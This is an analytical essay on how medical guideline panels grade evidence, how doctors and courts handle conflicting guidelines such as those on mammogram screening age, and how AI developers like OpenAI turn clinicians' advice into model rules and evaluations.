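Panels make such recommendations far more often than these situations arise. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers guidelines that the World Health Organization (WHO) issued from 2007 to 2012. Of the 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low certainty (95) or very low certainty (65).

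Alexander, Brito and colleagues then examined those 160 recommendations one by one in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*. Only 25 fit any of the five situations, and 73, slightly less than half, should have been conditional rather than strong. Another 29 were good practice statements, advice so obvious that it hardly needs a study. For the remaining 33, the reviewers thought the evidence deserved a higher rating than the panel had given it.

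More recent Irish guidelines had a higher rate. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations rested on low or very low certainty evidence or had no studies behind them. Half of the eight guidelines dealt with emergencies, in which trials are difficult and the first situation in the table is common. The researchers could fit roughly 70% of the cases that had any studies into one of the five situations, but none of the guidelines had offered that justification. A developer who read only the guideline could not have told whether a strong recommendation was a deliberate exception or the result of the panel's overconfidence.

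Chong and colleagues also collect explanations from earlier research. Some panel members fear that doctors will ignore conditional advice, some want to give health ministries a clear answer, and some are sure that a treatment works despite rating its evidence low.

Little of cardiology's advice is backed by the best evidence, even though the field has many large trials. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, found that only 98 of 1,434 recommendations (7%) from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) had high-quality evidence. The share was 24% for the American Society of Clinical Oncology. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of guidelines from 2013 to 2024, puts the share at 3% to 9% in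 the weakest areas of American and European cardiology, which include heart rhythm disorders and valve disease.

A developer can't avoid the problem by using only the best-supported advice. In the guidelines that Yao and colleagues studied, just 81 of the 1,434 cardiology recommendations were both strong and backed by high-quality evidence. A model limited to those would have little advice for most heart patients.

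Strong recommendations on low-quality evidence were much more common, with 232 in cardiology and 122 in cancer care. The reviewers judged that only 26 of the 232 and 40 of the 122 fit one of the five situations. But some of the rest are harmless. The reviewers' example of an unjustified one is that doctors should calculate and discuss a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure. Few people would want a trial of that, and Alexander and colleagues might have classed it as good practice. A developer reviewing strong advice on weak evidence should first check recommendations about drugs, tests and operations, where a wrong answer can hurt someone.

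### Why a B is not always a B

The Task Force gives each service a single letter grade. An A means high certainty that the net benefit is substantial. A B means high certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one. Doctors should offer services graded A or B. A C means that the net benefit is small, so doctors should offer the service selectively, according to the patient's circumstances and preferences. A D means that the Task Force recommends against the service, and an I means that the evidence is insufficient to judge.

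ACC/AHA panels use two grades. The class shows how far the benefit exceeds the risk, and the level describes the evidence. Their *2026 Guideline Methodology Manual* still has a section on both.

| System | Rating of the evidence | Rating of the advice | Meaning of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | High, moderate, low, very low | Strong or conditional, for or against | None |
| Task Force | Part of the letter grade | A, B, C, D or I | Offer the service |
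| ACC/AHA | A, B-R, B-NR, C-LD, C-EO | Class 1, 2a, 2b or 3 | Moderate-quality evidence, whatever the advice |

In the ACC/AHA system, the class shows how strong the advice is and the level shows what evidence supports it. Class 1 advice is strong, 2a moderate and 2b weak, while Class 3 covers treatments that have no benefit or do harm. Level B-R means randomized studies, B-NR nonrandomized studies, C-LD limited data and C-EO expert opinion. A heart guideline can therefore give strong advice on weak evidence by combining Class 1 with level C. A Task Force grade of C means almost the reverse, because it requires at least moderate certainty that the benefit is small.

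The categories in different grading systems don't correspond exactly, even when the reader knows what every letter means. ACC/AHA panels rate a good nonrandomized study as moderate quality, but under GRADE it starts at low. A 2a recommendation has no GRADE equivalent, because GRADE has only two strengths. European cardiologists use the same class numbers as the Americans, but their definition of Class II refers to conflicting evidence or divided opinion, as *Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy management* sets out. The American definition compares benefit with risk.

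The Task Force's B for mammograms isn't equivalent to "strong" in GRADE either. The Task Force judges whether the net benefit is large enough to offer screening to every woman in the group, whereas a strong GRADE recommendation means that nearly all of them would accept if they were well informed. The benefit can be large enough to justify the offer even when fewer would accept. A rubric could reasonably check that the model tells the 42-year-old about the offer, but a B doesn't justify taking points off when the model supports her decision to wait.

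Panels that read the evidence the same way can also disagree because they use different grading systems. The Task Force gave mammograms from age 75 an I, for insufficient evidence. GRADE's developers encourage panels to make a recommendation wherever possible, because doctors still have to decide what to do. A GRADE panel with the same doubts might issue a conditional recommendation for or against screening. Software that compared the two documents would report a conflict, although both panels would be telling doctors that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

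The GRADE group published *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations* with the confusion between grading systems in mind. At the time, the same evidence and advice could be graded "II-2, B", "C+, 1", or "strong evidence, strongly recommended", depending on the system. A developer is safer storing the original grade along with the system's name and its definition than converting every grade to one scale.

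### How far graders agree

Schünemann and colleagues write that trained people rate evidence reliably under GRADE, but also expect legitimate disagreements. The final rating depends heavily on earlier steps, such as judging the risk of bias in each study. Guyatt and colleagues cite studies that found low agreement between people using RoB 2, a leading tool for judging bias in randomized trials. Research teams also often misapply ROBINS-I, its counterpart for nonrandomized studies.

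Teams differ on how many flaws put a study at high risk of bias. The threshold was one serious flaw in a review of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding, two flaws in a review of red meat, and three in a review of antipsychotic drugs and fractures. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable. They doubt anyone will ever find the right threshold, because nobody knows how often such flaws distort results.

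Agreement was better on a narrower task. Two members of Yao's team independently judged whether strong advice on weak evidence met GRADE's conditions. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 for the cardiology guidelines and 0.81 for the cancer guidelines. Those scores are good, but both reviewers belonged to the same team and worked from the same five examples. Alexander and colleagues, who reviewed the WHO panels' work from outside, disputed the certainty rating in about one case in five.

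Language models have done much worse from memory. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 about the findings of 8,533 systematic reviews from the organization Cochrane, without showing it the text. GPT-5 chose the right one of five labels for the quality of the evidence 38.8% of the time. When the correct answer was that there wasn't enough evidence, it said so in only 37% of cases. GPT-4o had produced the answer key from the reviews' abstracts. In a manual check of 100 items, 86 were fully consistent with the source, so errors in the key can't explain most of the shortfall.

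The smaller GPT-4o-mini did put heart recommendations in roughly the right order, but its scores were close together. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gave the best evidence an average of just over 4.1 and limited data or expert opinion between 3.6 and 3.8. Wang and Chen take the ordering as a sign that the model tracks the confidence levels in the guidelines. But the gap is too small to help a patient, because expert opinion still scores well above the middle of the scale. Both models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Either way, a developer who already has the panel's grade can include it in the rule so that the model doesn't have to infer it.

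### What AGREE II measures

GRADE rates evidence and recommendations. AGREE II, which some developers might use to choose between guidelines, rates how a panel made and reported a whole guideline. AGREE Trust's *AGREE II Instrument* describes 23 items in six domains:

- scope and purpose
- stakeholder involvement
- rigour of development
- clarity of presentation
- applicability
- editorial independence

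Appraisers rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and finish with two overall judgments. Each domain then gets a percentage, for which KITE's *Agree Review*, from a rehabilitation research institute in Toronto, gives the formula:

$$\text{domain score} = \frac{\text{obtained} - \text{minimum possible}}{\text{maximum possible} - \text{minimum possible}} \times 100\%$$

Rigour of development has eight items. Suppose one appraiser's ratings add up to 45 and another's to 39, for a total of 84. The lowest possible total from two appraisers is 2 × 8 × 1 = 16, and the highest is 2 × 8 × 7 = 112. The score is (84 − 16) / (112 − 16), or 71%. Subtracting the minimum ensures that a guideline with the worst rating on every item gets 0%.

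The percentage can hide disagreement between appraisers. Two totals of 42 would also give 71%, and so would totals of 56 and 28, where one appraiser found the work perfect and the other found it mediocre. AGREE Trust doesn't require any particular level of agreement. It also advises against combining the six domains into one score, since excellent presentation could then make up for a poor search of the evidence.

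A developer might still want a cutoff, such as using only guidelines that score at least 70% for rigour, but the developer would have to choose the number. The manual for AGREE-REX, a companion tool that focuses on the recommendations themselves, sets no threshold between high and low quality because, as AGREE Trust explains, no data support one.

A cutoff can remove guidelines whose panels never searched the literature or concealed who paid for the work, but it can't settle a conflict between careful panels. The rigour items assess whether the panel searched systematically, considered benefits and harms, linked its advice to the evidence and sought outside review. Two panels can do all of that and still recommend starting mammograms at different ages, one at 40 and the other at 50. The heart disease guidelines that Bredehorst and colleagues compared often conflicted, even though most had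 very good methods.

Andrews and colleagues describe a conflict of this kind within a single guideline project. Two panels used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug that also prevents blood clots. The stroke panel put a high value on a small reduction in strokes, so it recommended clopidogrel. The panel on narrowed limb arteries recommended aspirin because the panel put a high value on avoiding large costs for small benefits. Both panels stated these values with their recommendations, and Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate.

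## What do clinicians and courts do when guidelines disagree?

When guidelines conflict, most doctors follow an organization or a colleague they trust. They seldom compare the evidence behind the guidelines. Courts in England and the United States usually accept a doctor's choice if enough competent doctors would defend it.

### Whom doctors follow

*Physician Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations Following Guideline Changes* (Radhakrishnan, Nowak et al., 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 871 American family doctors, internists and gynecologists. At the time, the USPSTF recommended routine mammograms from age 50, the American Cancer Society from 45, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) from 40. The doctors were asked which guideline they trusted most and whether they usually recommended screening to women with no family history of breast cancer. Yee gives the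 results in *'Inexplicably,' doctors support breast screening at 40*.

| Guideline trusted most | Share of doctors | Recommend screening at 40–44 | Recommend screening at 45–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACOG | 26.0% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| American Cancer Society | 23.8% | 86.5% | 94.7% |
| USPSTF | 22.9% | 60.8% | 72.4% |

Doctors' screening advice is clearly related to which guideline they trust most, but the survey can't show which comes first. A doctor who already sends women for mammograms at 40 may say she trusts the guideline that agrees with her. Three in five of the doctors who trusted the Task Force most recommended screening to women in their early 40s, although the Task Force wanted each woman to decide for herself. Some of these doctors may have discussed the decision with the patient first, which the survey didn't measure.

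Deborah Grady and Rita Redberg, two researchers who had questioned wider screening, called the findings "dispiriting" in an editorial. They considered the Task Force's guidelines the most transparent and the most free of conflicts of interest, and couldn't explain why doctors preferred other guidelines. The Task Force has itself recommended starting screening at 40 since 2024, so the starting age most of these doctors gave would now comply, but the yearly interval that 63% of them recommended for women aged 40 to 44 still wouldn't.

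Personal experience matters too. *Association Between Physicians' Experiences With Members of Their Social Network* (Pollack, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) used the same survey to study it. Doctors who knew someone with a poor prognosis whose cancer was not found through screening were more likely to recommend routine mammograms, according to AJMC's *How Physicians Handle Differing Guidelines on Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2017). This probably tilts doctors toward screening, because they remember a cancer that a mammogram might have caught, while nobody can identify which women had cancers that would never have harmed them.

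For *Perceived guideline clarity impacts guideline-concordant care for breast cancer screening* (2023), Nadler, Corrado and colleagues interviewed 18 family doctors around Toronto in 2020. At the time, Canada's task force advised against routine screening for women in their 40s but allowed for a woman's own preference. Almost all the doctors found this unclear. One read the guideline several times and took it to mean "just do whatever you have to do." Another agreed with a prominent radiologist who had complained that the task force's panel included no mammography specialists. Eighteen interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but they show that a doctor can depart from a guideline unintentionally.

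Colleagues and patients can also override a doctor's own view. *Scrutinizing screening*, a 2018 review of research on primary care and mammography, describes a study in which 89.6% of doctors would order a screening test they didn't usually recommend if the specialists they worked with recommended it. In another study, 40% of doctors thought women in their 40s didn't need screening, yet 62% of those doctors would order it if the patient asked.

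Conflict between guidelines is rarely the reason doctors give for departing from them. *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, a worldwide survey about long-lasting hives, includes 339 doctors who ignored or deviated from guidelines. Of these, 43.9% said they relied more on their own experience, and only 3.8% cited discrepancies or disagreement between the guidelines. The second figure may be low because hives are less contested than mammograms, or because many doctors read only one guideline and never notice a conflict.

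### Five ways to choose

The quickest method is to follow a protocol that an employer or specialty society has already chosen. The doctor checks which protocol applies, confirms that the patient fits it and carries it out. American pediatricians can do this by following the American Academy of Pediatrics where it disagrees with the federal government about vaccines. Whoever wrote the protocol then has to make the hard choices, and may also have relied on trust.

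*Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed "mindlines?"* (Gabbay and le May, 2004) reports on two years of observing English general practices. One doctor wrote her practice's heart failure protocol mostly from a local hospital's guidelines, because she respected the cardiologist in charge and assumed his team had reviewed all the evidence. She also drew on two published guidelines and her own habits. Her colleagues debated whether the draft was practical and how it would affect their pay, but rarely questioned the science. Some had assumed she used the national framework for heart disease, and they weren't concerned to learn that she hadn't.

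Gabbay and le May never saw a doctor work through the textbook steps of finding and appraising evidence for a patient. The doctors relied on "mindlines," the researchers' term for unwritten guidelines built from training, experience, brief reading and conversations with colleagues. The main observations come from one practice, with a second as a check, and they predate smartphones and AI search. But both practices had excellent local reputations, so bad doctors don't explain the result.

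A doctor with more time can appraise the competing guidelines by checking their dates, their grades, the evidence reviews behind them, and each panel's conflicts of interest and values. Doctors also use what they hear informally about guidelines. *Why do they do it?*, a 2020 study of low-value care, quotes a primary care doctor who dismissed one guideline as "some sort of compromise in order to avoid people getting angry." A model can't learn that from the published document. Even a perfect appraisal may not settle a disagreement between two careful panels, as in the mammogram dispute.

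Some conflicts disappear once the doctor checks which guideline was written for patients like hers, comparing age, risk, health system and access to tests. Many of the Toronto doctors skipped this step because they didn't realize they had to assess a woman's risk before applying advice for average-risk women. *Breast Cancer Screening Practices in a Tertiary Care Center*, a 2021 survey in Qatar, found that 23.8% of participants gave the starting age for screening from Qatar's own guideline and 24.4% gave the American one.

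Sometimes the foreign guideline is better known than the local one. *Attitude, Perceived Barriers, and Challenges Toward Implementing Resource-Appropriate Guidelines for Hematologic Malignancies*, a 2023 survey of doctors in Ethiopia, reports that 81.8% used guidelines from an American cancer network and 22.7% used the version for sub-Saharan Africa. Half said they lacked the technology to implement guidelines properly. A model trained mostly on American medical text could easily favor the American guidelines too, and recommend a test its user might be unable to get.

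Shared decision-making suits cases where guidelines conflict over values. The doctor explains that there is a real choice, describes the likely benefits and harms of each option, asks the patient what matters to her, and helps her reach a decision that fits those priorities. The 42-year-old would hear the estimates of deaths prevented and extra false alarms, then say how she feels about each.

Nadler and colleagues found that some doctors ordered mammograms on request without fully discussing the harms, sometimes because they didn't know the harms well and sometimes because they regretted an earlier case. Guidelines don't always prompt that discussion either. *Media Reporting of the 2024 US Preventive Services Task Force Mammography Guideline* points out that the 2024 recommendation doesn't explicitly mention informed decision-making, although the Task Force endorses it elsewhere for all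 its recommendations.

The most formal method is GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, whose name combines adoption, adaptation and development. A panel chooses a question, looks for existing guidelines and the systematic reviews behind them, and updates the reviews if there are newer studies. It then weighs the usual GRADE criteria, along with fairness and feasibility, using local information where possible. If its judgments match the original panel's, it adopts the recommendation unchanged. If local costs or values differ, it adapts the recommendation, for example by changing it from strong to conditional. If no existing guideline is good enough, it writes a new recommendation from the evidence.

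These methods need different information, and a model in a chat has only some of it.

| Method | Information needed | What a model in a chat has |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a protocol | Which employer, society or health system governs the patient's care | Nothing by default, but a hospital that deploys the model can supply its protocol |
| Appraise the guidelines | Full texts, dates, grades, evidence reviews, conflicts of interest | Much of it if the model can search, except what panels never published |
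| Match the population | Age, risk factors, location, available tests | Whatever the user reports or shares from her records, but no physical examination |
| Decide together | Likely results of each option, and the patient's priorities | The published figures, and her priorities if it asks |
| Adopt, adapt or write anew | Evidence tables, local costs and values, a panel to judge them | None of the panel's judgments, unless the developer convened one beforehand |

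GRADE-ADOLOPMENT is too slow for a doctor to use during an appointment, but it suits a developer fairly well because, like a health ministry, the developer decides in advance for people it will never meet. Adapting guidelines to local conditions is harder for the developer, though. A ministry knows which country it serves and what care costs there, whereas a chatbot's users may live anywhere, so one panel's judgment about cost or feasibility won't hold for all of them. Chat is best suited to shared decision-making, because a model can spend more time with a patient than a busy doctor can and repeat the figures as often as the patient likes.

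### How often does care follow guidelines?

Large studies tend to find that care matches guidelines a little more than half the time. McGlynn and colleagues reported in 2003 that American adults received about 55% of recommended care, and CareTrack, an Australian study, put the figure at 57% in 2012. In *Evaluation of clinical guideline implementations for cardiovascular diseases by German general practitioners*, a 2026 survey, 13.3% of doctors said they always implement the recommendations and more than two-thirds said they do so frequently. These self-reports seem more favorable, but they are hard to compare with the studies because "frequently" could mean 55% of the time.

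*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) tested the obvious explanation, that people don't follow guidelines because they don't know enough. The study linked drug purchases, hospital records and family ties for the whole population of Sweden and checked whether patients' purchases followed 63 guidelines on prescription drugs. If ignorance were the main problem, doctors and their families should follow the guidelines more closely than other people.

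Patients who were doctors, or had one as a partner, parent or child, followed guidelines 50.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for otherwise similar patients. Differences in income, education and recorded illness didn't explain the gap. Doctors themselves had an adherence rate 8.4 percentage points below everyone else's. The records don't identify the prescriber, so it is unclear whether the relatives wrote the prescriptions, gave advice or had no part in it.

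One reading is that informed patients know when a general rule doesn't fit them. The gap was narrower for drugs that pregnant women should never take than for drugs they may take when clearly needed, as one would expect if people were using judgment. Outside pregnancy, the gap also looked smaller for guidelines with stronger evidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

The other reading is that these departures are poor care. Finkelstein and colleagues cite research in which doctors who departed from prescribing guidelines had patients with worse outcomes, and they acknowledge that informed patients may be overconfident. Their own study measured purchases, not health, so it can't show which reading is right. The widest gap among the main groups of guidelines, 5.2 points, was for antibiotics. Those guidelines recommend narrower drugs partly to slow the spread of resistant bacteria,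 so a doctor's relative who takes a broader one may benefit slightly while adding to a risk for everyone else. A model used by millions might therefore be wrong to encourage the departure even if it helps the patient.

Where guidelines conflict, some apparent failures to follow one are compliance with another. In *Implementation of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Guidelines* (2021), Mahato, Ganesh and colleagues reviewed records from two New York clinics for patients whose blood pressure was too high under the 2017 cardiology guideline but acceptable under an older one. Trainee cardiologists noted the problem in 29.1% of cases and trainee internists in 10.3%. An internist who wrote nothing about a reading of 135 may have missed it or may have been correctly following the older guideline, and the records look the same in both cases.

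Usual practice makes a poor ground truth because a model trained to imitate what doctors do would learn their mistakes along with their justified exceptions.

### What courts require of a minority view

Courts have long had to distinguish professional disagreement from negligence. In 1954 John Bolam broke his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants, which carried a small risk of death. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of his peers accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

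A school is a group of qualified professionals who defend the same position on a disputed question. Under the Bolam test, a school can be very small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted that about 11 spinal specialists, out of more than 1,000 orthopedic surgeons and neurosurgeons, could be a responsible body.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. The judge should check that the experts weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The Lords expected such rejections to be rare. In England, the legal standing of a minority view therefore depends more on whether its reasoning is sound than on how many clinicians hold it.

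Some American states give more weight to how many professionals support a treatment. Pennsylvania's "two schools of thought" doctrine, as the state's Supreme Court stated it in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), protects a doctor whose treatment had the support of a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals in the field. The doctor has to prove that the school exists. One eminent supporter isn't enough, but the court set no minimum number. Texas rejected this kind of counting in 1977, and its courts ask what a reasonable and prudent doctor would have done in the same circumstances.

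In 2024, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a new restatement of malpractice law, which courts may adopt or ignore. According to Kaye and Appelbaum (2025), in *Medical malpractice coming changes and their impact on psychiatry*, the old standard was the skill and knowledge "normally possessed" by members of the profession, and the new one is the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among similar providers in similar circumstances. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, considers this a fundamental shift, because customary practice no longer defines reasonable care. A doctor who follows a common but bad practice is no longer protected if most doctors wouldn't defend it. However, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying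 heavily on prevailing practice for now.

The provision on guidelines is the important part for a minority position. Under it, evidence that a doctor complied with a "relevant and authoritative" guideline can be enough for a jury to find that she met an acceptable alternative standard of care. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) gives an example involving mammograms. A doctor discusses the pros and cons with a low-risk patient and, in line with the Task Force's position, advises her that she doesn't need one every year. Twenty months after her last mammogram, the patient learns that she has stage 3 breast cancer, and she sues. The Task Force's recommendation could support a verdict for the doctor without an expert witness on the standard of care. The patient's case would fail if her only evidence were that the American Cancer Society recommends yearly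 mammograms.

Hall, who helped write the restatement, defends this asymmetry by arguing that more than one approach is often reasonable, so departing from one guideline doesn't prove incompetence, and that many guidelines describe ideal care instead of the minimum. Stewart and Peck (2025), both prominent lawyers for plaintiffs, argue in *A Bridge Too Far* that the rule is unfair to patients. They object that guidelines conflict, that some panels have financial interests or write to protect their own members, and that nobody can cross-examine a document. Hall replies that patients can still call experts to attack the guideline, and that doctors will usually need an expert anyway to show that it applies.

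Hall's argument about mammograms seems right, because the Cancer Society's advice can't show that everyone who follows the Task Force is incompetent. The objection has more force when the group that wrote a guideline benefits from it. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, which Hall also discusses, a federal appeals court distrusted one set of guidelines because the professional groups behind them had moved from science to protecting their members in lawsuits. A developer that accepts any guideline from a respected society would miss this kind of self-interest.

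### Does the legal standard suit a developer?

Courts use these rules to decide whether a doctor's choice was acceptable, but a developer also needs to know which acceptable choice a model should recommend. The rules don't settle that, since starting mammograms now, waiting until 45 and leaving the decision to the woman would probably all be acceptable. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, draw a similar lesson from the restatement. Because following a guideline can excuse a doctor but departing from one doesn't prove malpractice, they warn that a model that bases its answers on guidelines may reason in a way that is "merely defensible rather than accurate."

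Scale is the more serious problem. If the 11 spinal surgeons were wrong, they would harm their own patients, and other surgeons' results might eventually expose the mistake. A model that gave every user the minority's advice would spread the same mistake much further and leave fewer patients on the other treatment for comparison. The courts also assume that a doctor has examined the patient and can explain why the unusual choice suited her. A developer should therefore require considerably more than Bolam does before making a minority position the model's only answer. Pennsylvania's requirement that a "considerable number" of doctors support the treatment is closer to an adequate test, but a large group can be wrong too. A developer that only counted doctors in 2016 would have found that most recommended yearly mammograms from 40.

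The law on what doctors must tell patients is a better fit. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician hadn't warned a woman with diabetes of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Other doctors would also have withheld the warning, but the UK Supreme Court ruled that this didn't settle the matter. Doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that a patient knows the risks she would consider significant and the reasonable alternatives. Some American states have a similar rule, while others base the duty on what doctors customarily disclose.

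In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court limited the alternatives a doctor must mention to those she judges reasonable. The Bolam test, with its Bolitho limit, applies to that judgment. Together, the two decisions mean that a small but well-reasoned school has a claim to be mentioned, but not to be the default. For the 42-year-old, the model would describe starting now and waiting as options that respected bodies support, and leave out a theory that no responsible group of doctors defends. The developer still has to judge which groups are responsible and whether their reasoning holds up, which in court requires expert witnesses on both sides.

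## How do AI developers turn expert advice into rules today?

Developers consult experts too, but in private, and they publish only some of what they do with the advice. OpenAI has described how it worked with clinicians to change ChatGPT's replies to people in mental distress. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also publish general principles for their models to follow. These documents explain little about how developers turn a disagreement between experts into a single instruction.

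### OpenAI's guides for mental health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process. OpenAI first maps the types of harm that could arise, then starts measuring them with tests, real conversations and user research. Next, outside experts in mental health and safety review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then trains the model and adjusts the product to reduce unsafe replies. Finally, it measures the results and makes further changes.

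OpenAI puts the rules into detailed guides it calls taxonomies. They describe how to recognize a type of sensitive conversation and how the model should and shouldn't respond. OpenAI uses them to train and score the model. The post covers three areas (psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the model) and includes two sample replies, but it doesn't reproduce the taxonomies.

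More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed in at least one of four ways: writing ideal replies, analyzing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, or giving high-level guidance. Someone who only rated replies may never have seen a taxonomy, so this doesn't mean that all of them approved the rules.

OpenAI reported large improvements after an October 2025 update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model.

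| Area | Drop in noncompliant replies in real use | Compliance in automated tests, before and after | Drop in undesired replies, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The first two columns of figures compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. Each automated test used more than 1,000 conversations chosen to provoke bad replies, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Even rare failures matter because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly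 1.2 million people.

Compliance here means agreement with OpenAI's own taxonomy. A rise from 27% to 92% shows that the model learned to follow the taxonomy, but the score would rise just the same if the taxonomy were wrong. The clinicians' ratings are a better check on the taxonomy, although some of the raters may have helped shape it. None of the figures measure whether users were better off afterward.

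### What happened when the clinicians disagreed?

The clinicians reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability. Two people who sort replies into only two groups will often agree by luck, though, and kappa, the measure of agreement used for the guideline reviewers above, corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

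Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each clinician approved half of the replies, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. The post doesn't give the clinicians' approval rate, so readers can't tell which kappa range is closer to the truth.

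Clinicians might disagree about whether a model should contradict a user's delusion, and OpenAI published examples of both approaches on the same day. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a distressed user believes that newscasters are reading her thoughts. The approved reply neither accepts nor denies this, but tells her that such experiences can be a symptom of stress and suggests talking to a clinician or someone she trusts. In the post about mental health, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the sample reply tells him outright that no aircraft can do that.

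Both replies follow the general rule against affirming unfounded beliefs. But a clinician who avoids arguing with delusions might mark the second reply down, while another might find the first too evasive. Anyone writing a rule detailed enough to score replies on this point has to favor one reply or accept both.

OpenAI writes that measuring disagreement helps it see where professional opinions differ and how to align the model with "sound clinical judgment." OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose between the opinions. It could have followed the majority, asked a senior clinician to decide, accepted more than one kind of reply, or left disputed cases out of the tests. Leaving out disputed cases would probably raise the compliance score without improving the model.

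OpenAI's later accounts give more detail about who approves its rules, but they don't explain how it resolves disagreements between clinicians. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. It added that real consensus is often possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely. That may well work for clinicians too, but OpenAI was describing consensus among its own staff.

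More tests have followed. Developers need them to find out whether training worked, but like the earlier ones, they can't show that a developer chose the right expert to follow. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced a set of tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. In June, OpenAI reported that its free default model performed about as well as its most advanced models on health, but as Southern (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, this result again came from the company's own evaluations.

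### What the Model Spec requires on disputed questions

Several of the defaults in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec apply to the 42-year-old who asks about mammograms.

One rule is that the model should take an objective point of view unless a user or a business building on the model explicitly instructs it otherwise. For factual questions, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions, it should generally give context without taking a side. When several views are significant, it should present the best arguments for each and give the views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support."

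Acceptance and evidence can favor different views, as they arguably did in 2016, when most American doctors recommended mammograms from age 40 and the USPSTF recommended them only from 50. A model could arguably follow the rule by giving most of its answer to either view. The mammogram question also mixes facts with values, so neither the instruction for factual questions nor the one for moral questions fits it exactly.

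Under another rule, the model should be open about how confident it is, and deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding counts as a form of lying. This is a strong reason to tell the woman that medical bodies disagree, because if she hears only the Task Force's advice, she will probably assume that other doctors agree with it.

On medical, legal and financial matters, the model should provide information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. It should also add a short disclaimer or suggest professional help. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. A good reply explains that a drop in blood pressure often causes this, lists common reasons for the drop and describes when to see a doctor. A reply that says "You have orthostatic hypotension" (the medical name for the drop) breaks the rule. In a similar example about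 buying a stock, a refusal that offers no help also breaks it. A business that builds on the model can change this default, but its users can't.

This rule conflicts with the invented rubric described at the beginning, which gave a higher score for telling the woman to start mammograms now than for helping her decide. If the people who write the rubrics don't check them against the specification, a developer can publish one rule and unintentionally train the model to follow a different one.

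### What changed by October 2026

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in the October 2026 edition: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

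The model should still be objective by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. A woman who sounds anxious about cancer should therefore get the same account of the evidence as one who sounds annoyed by screening. The model can still use what it knows about her. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, describes a new section on memories and earlier conversations, which says the model should weigh how useful this information is against the risk that it is outdated or misunderstood. If she mentioned her mother's breast cancer months ago, it would be worth raising. Neither article lists a change to the rule on medical advice.

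Honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following relevant professional norms. Following these norms works when professionals agree, but they disagree about mammograms.

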